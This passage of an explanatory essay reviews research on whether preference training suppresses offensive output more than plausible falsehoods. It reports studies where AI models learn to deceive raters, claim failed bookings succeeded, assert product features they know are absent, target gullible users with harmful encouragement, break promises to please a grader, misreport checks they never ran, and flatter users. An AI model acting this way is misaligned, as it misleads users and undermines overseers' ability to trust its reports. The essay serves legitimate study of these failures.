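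### The rules the raters followed

Ouyang and colleagues chose and instructed their raters in a way that should have favoured detecting offence. Applicants had to flag sensitive speech and rank answers much as the researchers did, write good answers to sensitive prompts, and say for which topics and cultural groups they could recognise sensitive speech. No part of the selection specifically tested whether applicants could check a fact.

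Noticing offence was not enough to suppress it, however, because raters producing training data put helpfulness to the user above both truthfulness and harmlessness. They put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. During training, a rater could therefore choose an answer they recognised as offensive or false because it did what the user had asked.

The raters also marked about 7% of the reward model's training prompts as containing sensitive content and about 19% as tasks to answer from a supplied text, so they probably saw fewer comparisons involving offence than comparisons in which invented content was easy to check. That could explain why invented content fell further, regardless of how well they detected each fault.

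The researchers also told raters to reward epistemic humility, meaning answers that acknowledge uncertainty, and they suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately and listed the factors involved.

This result matters because Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues found that people often prefer a false answer to an admission of ignorance. Raters given different instructions may reward the admission instead, which would help keep training from favouring falsehoods that raters miss.

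A humble tone doesn't guarantee a true answer. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT replied that there was no clear answer, but that some experts believe it helps the brain come out of its altered state. The reply ended with the caveat that no hard evidence supported any of these theories, but the experts were made up. Ouyang and colleagues attribute such answers to a lack of training prompts with false premises.

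### Little offence to learn from

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju trained small models on comparisons that Bai and colleagues had published. Training made the models less truthful but barely changed their toxicity. It also raised their agreement with stereotypes by about 150%.

These results only partly fit the common view. Truthfulness did fare worse than inoffensiveness, but contrary to that view, preference training didn't remove offence in these models. The loss of truthfulness is also weak evidence about raters' choices, because it came mostly from supervised fine-tuning.

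The comparisons help explain the flat result for toxicity. Scored automatically from 0 to 1, the answers that raters chose averaged 0.13 for toxicity, and those they rejected averaged 0.18. This small difference suggests that few pairs contained one insulting answer and one clean one. Even if raters caught every insult they saw, the reward model may have had little to learn from.

This could also happen to a newer model that is already polite. If it almost never insults anyone, further comparisons between its answers will provide little information about insults but will still include factual errors. Developers can avoid this by having raters provoke the model into insults, as Bai and colleagues did for part of their data.

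The rise in agreement with stereotypes is harder to reconcile with the idea that training suppresses offence. A model can agree with a stereotype politely, and a toxicity scorer would give the reply a low score. InstructGPT showed a milder version of this pattern. It was no less biased than GPT-3 on two tests of stereotypes, and it scored worse on one measure of bias when prompted to use respectful language. Ouyang and colleagues caution that this measure reflects how certain a model is of its choice, whether or not the choice is a stereotype.

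Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) measured open and hidden prejudice separately in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. To measure hidden prejudice, they showed models text in African American English and in standardised American English and compared the traits the models associated with the writers. To measure open prejudice, they asked the models directly about Black people. Training with human feedback made the openly stated stereotypes weaker and more favourable, but had no clear effect on the hidden prejudice against speakers of the dialect.

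This is some of the best evidence that preference training works on what raters can see. However, it compares open and hidden prejudice, which are both kinds of offence. It suggests that training can miss hidden offence just as it can miss a plausible falsehood.

### Both faults in one training run

More recent models allow a closer comparison, because the developers of Tulu 3 and OLMo 3 have published versions from successive stages of training. Zahraei and colleagues had these versions summarise their documents. A language model then judged whether each summary reported the claim accurately, and its verdicts agreed almost perfectly with those of human annotators on a sample of 100 summaries.

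The table covers only the documents whose claims models tend to reject. It shows how often the summaries reported those claims accurately after supervised fine-tuning and at the end of training. The stages in between were direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

| Claim in the document | Documents | Tulu 3 8B, before | Tulu 3 8B, after | OLMo 3 7B, before | OLMo 3 7B, after |
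|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias | 282 | 90.8% | 50.0% | 95.7% | 82.6% |
| Health or scientific misinformation | 104 | 78.8% | 56.7% | 88.5% | 77.9% |
| False statement of fact | 52 | 94.2% | 67.3% | 84.6% | 86.5% |

Training made both Tulu 3 and OLMo 3 less likely to report prejudiced claims accurately, and the effect was larger than for misinformation or false facts. In Tulu 3, accurate reports fell by 41 points for prejudiced claims, 22 for misinformation and 27 for false facts. In OLMo 3, they fell by 13 points for prejudiced claims and 11 for misinformation, but rose by two for false facts.

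Of these results, this one most clearly supports the order that the common view predicts, although the difference in OLMo 3 is small. In the reward-model test with templates, by contrast, prejudiced claims lowered the reward less than false facts did. Both findings can be true, since real summaries vary in style and the reward model responded differently to them.

The Tulu result is limited evidence about the common view for two reasons. GPT-4o judged the comparisons, so the result is not about human raters. The falsehoods were also, once again, ones that the models tended to recognise, so the result does not show whether training would stop a model from inventing a birthday.

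### A falsehood that replaces an offensive claim

An inaccurate summary is a false statement, and a reader who hasn't seen the document can't tell. Some responses were refusals or included an open correction, which at least warns the reader. Others reversed the document's claim without saying so. In one example, GPT-4o summarised a document claiming that people with mental illness are inherently dangerous to others as research that had found no evidence for this.

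Direct preference optimization made such silent reversals much more common. In the 70B version of Tulu 3, they rose from 6.2% to 46.9% of summaries of documents containing social bias or misinformation. Accurate reports fell from 90.9% to 36.3%, while hedged summaries rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%.

The model now passed on fewer objectionable claims but wrote plausible falsehoods about its sources more often, so the two faults are not independent. A measure of offensiveness would show only an improvement, because the reversed summary sounds decent and is often closer to the truth about the world. Detecting the falsehood requires comparing the summary with the document.

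To find out whether safety training was responsible, the researchers trained an 8B model with and without the safety examples. They compared how often summaries were accurate for claims the model accepts and for claims it rejects. Removing the safety examples reduced the gap between these rates from 40.4 to 32.9 points on the documents about social bias and misinformation, but increased it from 20.8 to 25.0 points on facts and mathematics.

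Zahraei and colleagues call safety training a primary driver of the problem on the first group of documents, which seems too strong because about four-fifths of the gap remained without it. The model's score on safety tests fell from 80 to 48, so the filtering did remove a good deal of safety training. Most of the gap must come from something else, perhaps the model's general tendency to restate what it already treats as true.

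Changing the preferred answers had a larger effect. The researchers reran only the preference stage on the supervised version of Tulu 3 8B, using 1,119 pairs in which the accurate summary was preferred. The overall gap fell to 10.7 points, compared with 21.6 for the released version at the same stage. This is good evidence that the choice of preference pairs affects how often a model misreports its sources, although the new set was also far smaller and more specialised than the original.

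These documents were artificial, and their confident tone seems to have made the reversals more frequent. When seven models summarised 328 real posts containing health misinformation, only two of 4,592 responses silently reversed a claim. Most of the inaccurate summaries made the claim sound less certain than the post did. The researchers did not test whether the retrained Tulu model had become more offensive or less capable, so its greater accuracy may have come with more offensive output.

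## Experiments on whether training makes falsehoods more convincing

Falsehoods that survive preference training may be harder to catch than those it removes. This happens in the earlier example of ten equally likely falsehoods. Before training, raters notice a randomly chosen falsehood 18.5% of the time, and the glaring one accounts for about half of these detections. Once training has almost eliminated the glaring falsehood, the average detection rate falls to about 10%.

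No single falsehood becomes more convincing in this example. The result would be worse if training also taught the model to argue better for the same wrong answer, because people would then accept errors they used to catch.

### Three minutes to check an answer

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge answers from models before and after preference training. They distinguished three rewards. The true reward depends on whether an answer matches the gold label, and the human reward depends on whether a person with limited time approves of it. The proxy reward is the automatic score that training uses in place of a person. They expected a model trained on the proxy to win more human approval without being correct more often.

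In the reading task, a model based on Llama 2 7B answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The researchers tried two proxy rewards. One was a reward model trained on people's verdicts on such arguments, and the other was a general reward model trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers.

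In the programming task, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote solutions to difficult problems. A solution counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, 34 on average, but the proxy reward required it to pass only the two easiest. This imitated human checking fairly well. People in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program, and the proxy correlated with their verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

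For the final test, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer to a reading question. They could consult the passage, but reading all of it would take about 15 minutes, so they could only search it for evidence. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew which version of the model had produced the answer or program.

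| Result | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Share of verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that people accepted, rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 percentage points in programming.

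Wen and colleagues calculated this rate only from questions the model got wrong both before and after training. Since each reading question had two options, the model gave the same wrong answer both times and only its argument changed. The rise therefore can't come from the model switching to more plausible wrong answers.

In programming, approval and wrong verdicts rose by almost the same amount (14.3 and 14.4 points). If correctness stayed the same, nearly all the extra approvals were of wrong programs. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so they hadn't become lazier.

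The trained reading model often invented more convincing evidence. In one case it supported a wrong answer about the finances of academic publishing with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the rater cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. One of its programs passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clearer layout let the rater find the mistake.

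### Stories that the model never saw in full

A later check of the code casts doubt on what these results show about ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training program cut each passage off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They had GPT-4o compare the shortened passages with the originals, and in 86–88% of cases it judged that the shortened version lacked enough information to answer the question.

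The reward model received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the story, so it could not check quotations. A model trained with this reward can't learn to answer most questions correctly, but it can learn to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason step by step before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original set-up, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

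Several things had changed at once, so the researchers ran another test to isolate the effect of the missing text. They kept the newer model and the step-by-step reasoning, but shortened the stories and hid them from the reward model again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement depended on access to the story. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, which suggests that the newer model or the step-by-step reasoning had removed part of the original problem.

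This critique also has gaps. Chandna and colleagues repeated only the reading experiment with the general reward model and didn't run a new human study, so they measured whether the model became more accurate, not whether its remaining errors became harder to catch. A model that is right 72% of the time could still argue more convincingly for its wrong answers.

Even in that case, greater accuracy would matter to users. Suppose the false positive rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original experiment, while accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. The share of all answers that were both wrong and accepted would fall from about 24% to 20%. If accuracy instead stayed at 50%, that share would rise from about 23% to 35%.

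The original authors replied that they had designed the experiment to use shortened texts and limited information, which they consider part of a realistic human evaluation. The first author added that the judges in an earlier study of debate, which supplied the verdicts for the task-specific reward, hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other help in checking arguments, and that the original paper doesn't mention these features. A table in the original paper's appendix does show that the reward model's inputs leave out the story, but a reader could easily miss it.

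The reply is partly right, because raters often can't check a source, and a reward model trained on their choices may have the same weakness. But a developer who wanted accurate answers about a story would normally let the language model read it, since a model that can't read the story can do little to earn reward except be more persuasive.

The criticism applies less to the programming result, because only about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short. But the model's programs had to fit into 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that people found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues didn't test how much of the effect this explains.

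Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true reward as a control. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less. If the control used the same shortened stories, missing information can't explain the whole effect, and the proxy reward must have contributed. The reading control makes the true reward look somewhat better than it should, though, because nothing in that reward encouraged good explanations. People often found the arguments unconvincing and marked themselves unsure, which counted as rejecting the answer.

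The experiment still shows that people accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained on a reward that couldn't distinguish true answers from false ones. It doesn't show how large the effect would be if the model had the facts and could earn a high reward by reporting them.

### A shop assistant with the facts in front of it

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang and colleagues tested an assistant that helped a customer choose among three products in an online shop. The assistant could see a table of the products' features, but the customer saw only the prices. The customer wanted one particular feature, such as an 8K screen, and the researchers varied whether the table listed that feature as present, absent or not specified for the cheapest product.

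They ran 3,600 of these scenarios and had a language model classify what the assistant claimed. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B told the customer that the cheapest product had the feature.

| What the assistant's information said | Positive claims before training | Positive claims after training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

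Since the three conditions were equally common, the assistant's information supported about 73% of its positive claims before training and 39% afterwards. Cramér's V, which measures the association between the facts and the claims from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), fell from 0.575 to 0.269.

The bottom row matters most because the assistant had information that the feature was absent, so missing knowledge can't explain why it claimed otherwise. It correctly told customers the feature was absent 61.9% of the time before training and only 25.8% of the time afterwards. This comes close to the test proposed earlier for separating the explanations, in which training replaces true answers with false ones that raters can't detect.

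However, the feedback came from a language model rather than people. *Machine Bullshit* calls the method reinforcement learning from human feedback, but it took its trained models from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), where Llama 3.1 70B played the customer. Llama compared pairs of conversations and chose the better one, producing 10,000 training comparisons for each kind of shop or service. The experiment therefore shows what happens if customers reward good news that they can't check, but not how often real customers do this, since some might distrust a salesman who always says yes.

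The detection rate from the worked example was close to zero here, because the simulated customer rated the conversation without seeing the features. Training should then favour a false "yes" whenever customers like it better than a true "no". The results match this prediction. *RLHS* reports that satisfaction kept rising during training while the actual benefit of the purchases fell below zero, so buying nothing would have been better on average. The problem shrank when the simulated customer gave feedback after learning how the purchase had turned out.

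Some of the assistant's misleading statements also did more harm after training. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each form of misleading language reduced the customer's benefit, which they scored from −1 for a product without the feature to 1 for the cheapest suitable one. Paltering, the use of true but misleading statements, reduced it by 0.49 before training and 0.89 afterwards, and also became much more common. The harm from unverified claims hardly changed, going from 0.58 to 0.53.

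These figures come closest in the study to showing that misleading answers became more convincing. But they measure the quality of purchases, which depends on both how important the omitted fact was and whether the customer believed the answer.

### How the Bullshit Index works

Liang and colleagues also wanted to know whether training had confused the assistant about the facts or made it less committed to reporting them. Following Frankfurt's idea of bullshit as indifference to truth, they compared the probability $p$ that the model gives to a statement with its explicit claim $y$, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". The Bullshit Index is

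$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

Here $\mu_1$ is the average probability for statements the model claims are true, $\mu_0$ is the average for those it claims are false, $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of all the probabilities, and $q$ is the share of statements the model claims are true. $r$ is an ordinary correlation between belief and claim. An index near 0 means that claims follow beliefs closely, and an index of 1 means that they are unrelated.

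Suppose a model assigns four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, which have a standard deviation of 0.316. If it labels the first two true and the other two false, then $\mu_1 = 0.8$, $\mu_0 = 0.2$ and $q = 0.5$. Its correlation is $(0.6/0.316)\times 0.5 = 0.95$, so its index is 0.05. The table compares this model with three others that assign the same probabilities.

| Behaviour | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Index |
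|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports its beliefs | True | True | False | False | 0.05 |
| Says "true" more readily | True | True | True | False | 0.27 |
| Ignores its beliefs | True | False | False | True | 1.00 |
| Always says the opposite | False | False | True | True | 0.05 |

A model that lies consistently gets the same low index as an honest one, and only the sign of $r$ distinguishes them. The index therefore measures indifference to truth rather than dishonesty, in line with Frankfurt's distinction between the two.

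After training, the index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). The model made positive claims far more often, including when it assigned them a low probability, while its beliefs changed much less. This supports the view that training made the model less likely to report what it believed to be true, rather than less able to recognize the truth.

The model in the table's second row still ranks the statements correctly and has only lowered its threshold for saying "true", yet its index is 0.22 higher than the honest model's. Part of the measured rise could come from a similar change. A lower threshold also produces falsehoods, but that is a less serious fault than ignoring the facts altogether. If a model called every statement true, the index would be undefined because $\mu_0$ would have no values to average.

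### Raters' feedback and users' feedback

The simulated customers gave feedback on their own conversations, whereas paid raters usually judge answers to someone else's question, often under written guidelines and sometimes with instructions to look things up. Users have more at stake, but they may rate an answer by whether they liked it, and the conversation may give the model a lot of information about them.

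In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users as the reward. In one setting, a user asked the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users disliked hearing about the error, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.

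The researchers then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to try to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the false confirmations, but the assistant learned instead to steer people away from booking by raising doubts about the weather. That deception was harder to catch, because a traveller would eventually discover that a confirmed ticket didn't exist but might never realise that the doubts had been an excuse.

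In another setting, simulated users discussed personal problems such as drug use with the assistant. Only 2% of users rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour, and their background information suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the assistant. The assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice.

A paid rater is harder to target in this way. Williams and colleagues explain that a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that are common among raters. They note that the method Bai and colleagues used is an exception, because raters talked with the model themselves and so revealed something of their own views.

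The protection is weaker against plausible falsehoods than against flattery. Knowing what someone believes makes it easier to flatter them well, but a wrong birthday doesn't have to be tailored to the reader, since almost nobody knows the right one.

Williams and colleagues also ran standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy. Scores often didn't change, even for models trained entirely on exploitable feedback. So in the booking setting, training made a model much more deceptive without making it noticeably more offensive. The common view predicts this pattern, but it is easy to explain here because the starting model was already polite and the simulated users had no reason to reward insults. The toxicity test also used prompts quite unlike those in training.

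These users were all simulated, and the researchers wrote some of their preferences to be exploitable. Meta has trained models on feedback from real users but did not report the effect on truthfulness. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward model that predicted whether a user would mark a reply with a heart, which users did for about one message in a thousand.

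The most strongly trained version received 28% more hearts in a live test with at least a million prompts for each version. Its tone became more cheerful, while its helpfulness score, based on expert annotators' preferences, fell by 16%. It also said "bye" in 2.8% of replies, up from 0.7%, because users often gave hearts at the end of a conversation. The reward model sometimes penalised proper refusals, since people rarely give hearts to refusals. These results confirm that users and paid raters reward different things, but more cheerful replies and goodbyes don't show that training makes falsehoods more convincing.

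Chandna and colleagues' doubts concern ordinary training on paid raters' choices. They accept that training on users' feedback has misled people in deployed systems. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) mentions a likely example, the GPT-4o update that OpenAI rolled back in April 2025 because it was excessively flattering.

### Rewards for changing people's minds

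A reward model can also be trained on how far earlier conversations shifted people's opinions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a study in which 76,977 adults in Britain discussed political issues with language models that tried to persuade them. At each turn, a language model wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one that the reward model scored as most persuasive.

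For the open models in the study, this increased the average shift in opinion by 2.32 points on a 100-point scale and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. A language model with web search rated the claims' accuracy, and its ratings correlated closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample (0.84).

The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making more claims rather than the reason people were persuaded. The selected replies contained more factual claims, and conversations with more claims tended to be more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by another 2.5 percentage points, but it didn't become significantly more persuasive. Inaccurate claims also didn't predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

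The experiment is valuable because it involved real people and a reward based on their reactions. But it measured changes of opinion, and participants didn't have to judge whether each claim was true, so it doesn't show whether the false claims had become harder to detect.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found a larger drop in truthfulness with simulated audiences. Training models to compete for customers raised sales by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. In simulated elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, even though the models were told to stay truthful. Accuracy fell only modestly with real participants, which is a reason not to treat simulated effects as estimates for people, though the tasks and measures also differ.

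### Learning what the grader rewards

In all these experiments, a model could become misleading simply because training reinforced whatever scored well, even if the model had no information about who was scoring it. A model that had learned to predict what its grader rewards could also adapt to a new grader's blind spots without more training.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. When developers want the same behavior that the grader rewards, a model that follows the developers behaves identically to one that follows the grader. The researchers therefore gave the model false beliefs in which what the developers wanted conflicted with what the grader rewarded.

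They did so by training copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the automated grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. Another learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool on a programming task that it could finish only with that tool.

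A version of the model from late in the run broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version the rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

The researchers checked whether later versions had just become more responsive to the documents in general. They planted opposing preferences about harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average over 14 tests, later versions followed the grader's preference more when it conflicted with that of users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The increase in following the grader was clear in some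 tests and uncertain in others, so it may depend on the task.

The grader in these documents was an automated process, and nobody measured whether the model's lies fooled people, so extending this result to preference training is conjecture. If a model treated the reward model as its grader and had learned that raters rarely check dates, it might confidently give an invented date because it predicted that the falsehood would go undetected.

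The same tendency could also make a model more honest. When it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, the late version of o3 broke its promise 9% of the time, compared with 24% for the early version. Such a model would have an incentive to tell the truth wherever it expected the grader to recognise a lie, so the grader's ability to check answers matters more as training continues.

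## Observation of deployed systems: both faults in current models

Most of these experiments used small models, simulated users or training runs designed to bring out a fault. The chatbots in use in late 2026 are much more capable, and their developers have worked to reduce both offence and error. Evidence about them comes from system cards, in which developers report their own tests of a new model, and from outside firms.

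In August 2026 OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, on difficult prompts involving hate, and 1.8% of its responses broke the company's rules. The same model had a "hallucination rate" of 92% on a test of factual knowledge by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026). These are percentages of different things, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless.

### What the hate scores measure

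OpenAI explains in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it builds its safety tests from real conversations that its existing models handled badly. It introduced these tests because models had scored almost perfectly on easier ones, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

The choice of prompts greatly affects how often a model's responses break the rules. In July 2025 OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent, a version that could carry out tasks on the web, on an easier and a harder set of prompts. None of its responses to the easier hate prompts broke the rules. On the harder set, 7.4% of its responses to prompts about non-violent hate broke them, as did 19.7% of its responses to prompts about threatening harassment.

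Newer models don't always do better. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Instant broke the rules on 23.0% of difficult harassment prompts, compared with 16.4% for GPT-5.1 Instant, and on 19.8% of difficult hate prompts, compared with 10.3%. OpenAI has changed its tests since then, so the fall to 1.8% by August 2026 may be due as much to changes in the prompts as to changes in the models.

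The August test may also have been very small. Every hate score in its results is 1.000, 0.982 or 0.965, which would fit 57 prompts with no failures, one failure or two. If so, GPT-5.6 Sol's 1.8% failure rate reflects a single bad response, and its true failure rate on prompts of this kind could be from almost zero to about 9%.

These tests also measure something slightly different from offensive output as defined at the start. They count any response that OpenAI's policy forbids, including hateful text, such as a racist joke, that a user asked for and may not feel insulted by.

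### Factual errors that users noticed

OpenAI tested for factual errors using ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a mistake by an earlier model. It measured how often the new model made any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was much less likely to repeat the flagged mistakes. On the safety tests, GPT-6 Astra did as well as GPT-5.6 Sol or better.

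The factual test and the hate test both use difficult conversations from real use, but a conversation enters the factual test only if a user noticed something wrong. If a model gave a wrong birthday and the user believed it, nobody flagged the conversation. The test counts every error in the new response, which partly makes up for this, but it still concentrates on subjects where users could catch a mistake. It could therefore show a large improvement even if the falsehoods that users miss remained as common as before.

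Two of OpenAI's other tests come closer to measuring falsehoods that are hard to see from the answer alone, and GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both. In one, the model gets a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool doesn't work. A user who sees only the answer may assume that the model looked things up. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem about ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. The other test uses programming tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty. GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work about four times as often as GPT-6 Astra, for example by claiming to have run checks that it hadn't.

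Anthropic's findings are more mixed. In its tests of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found a surprising number of cases where the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of, which is the problem DeVilling described.

Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinated and flattered users markedly less than Sonnet 4.6, but was discouraging, dismissive or moralising slightly more often. This is the reverse of what the common view would suggest. Dismissive replies are usually too mild to count as toxic, but users notice them immediately. Training against flattery may have made the model colder.

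Even perfect tests of hard cases would not show which fault users meet more often, because that also depends on how often each situation arises. Suppose one conversation in a thousand resembles the difficult hate prompts, and one in twenty asks for a fact the model doesn't know. With failure rates of 1.8% and 92%, a million conversations would produce 18 hateful responses and 46,000 wrong answers. If difficult hate prompts were ten times as common, the same model would produce 180 hateful responses.

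### How often models guess

The 92% comes from AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and the sciences. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the exact definition:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The formula for the hallucination rate leaves out correct answers. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong, gives partial answers to 4 and declines the other 16. Its hallucination rate is 20 out of the 40 questions it didn't get fully right, or 50%. A model that answers 90 correctly, gets 5 wrong and declines 5 also has a rate of 50%, but it makes a quarter as many false statements.

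The firm also reports a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. An answer of "I don't know" counts as zero, so guessing improves the expected score only if the guess is more likely to be right than wrong.

In autumn 2026, hallucination rates varied widely among the leading models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google was still rolling out both Gemini models to selected users at the time.

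The next table shows the October rates as answers per 100 questions. The number of correct answers for Claude Opus 5.5 follows from its net score and hallucination rate.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65 | about 17 | about 17 | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | about 5 | about 37 | 11% | 54 |
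| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | about 2 | about 50 | 4% | 46 |

Claude Opus 5.5 gave about eight times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Argon, but also 17 more correct ones, so their net scores are close. A user who can check the answers might prefer Claude. Someone who will believe every answer might be better off with Argon, depending on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

Artificial Analysis keeps part of the benchmark's question set private, and across 86 models the net scores on public and private questions were almost identical (a correlation of 0.991). Exposure to the public questions in training therefore doesn't seem to explain the models' scores.

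The hallucination rate warrants more caution. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% for that model in September, on the previous version of the test, while GPT-6 Astra had 51%. On the new version, Argon's rate fell to 4% and GPT-6 Astra's hardly changed. The firm says it removed questions that had become too easy. But models mostly get easy questions right, and correct answers don't count towards the rate, so something else about the test or the model probably changed as well.

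The rate counts wrong answers, although the firm describes it as a tendency to guess. A model that has learned a false date and is sure of it will raise the rate without guessing. No one tested whether readers would believe the wrong answers, but many probably would, since few people could judge answers to specialised questions on both law and software.

### Whether guessing can be trained away

The spread from 4% to 59% rules out the strongest form of the claim that guessing is hard to train away, namely that guessing is an unavoidable result of how language models work. Two Google models guess much less than their rivals and still answer about half the questions or more correctly.

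Rates have also changed quickly within one company's models, and not always downward. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51%, down from its predecessor's 92%, and its accuracy was slightly higher. On the current version of the test, OpenAI's rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one. Less than a year later, several leading models gave many more correct answers than wrong ones.

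Some of this reduction may not need training. Kalai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro answer each question twice and abstain if its answers disagreed, and the implied hallucination rate fell from about 97% to 23%. The questions were different from those in AA-Omniscience, so the percentages aren't comparable with that benchmark's, but the drop shows that a simple rule for abstaining can greatly reduce hallucination.

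In both cases, the model also gave fewer correct answers. Argon's accuracy in September was five points lower than that of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, an older Google model that scored far worse on the firm's overall index of intelligence. This is probably because Argon declined some questions that the older model would have guessed correctly, not because it knew less. Argon would therefore appear worse than the older model on a test with no penalty for wrong answers.

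Plausible falsehood may be hard to train away for commercial reasons more than technical ones. Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues found that many people preferred a false answer to an admission of ignorance, and Argon failed to fully answer about half the questions. A company could know how to make its model abstain and still decide that its customers would dislike the result.

The low rates also may not extend to long essays. The questions in AA-Omniscience are about particular facts, so a model has an obvious opportunity to say that it doesn't know. In a long essay, nobody asks about each date separately, so a model that abstains well on direct questions might still fill gaps with invented detail.

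### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Outsiders rarely learn which change in training altered a deployed model's behaviour. An exception is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. OpenAI described what happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and better use of the model's memory of past conversations. It had also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings had probably made the model more agreeable.

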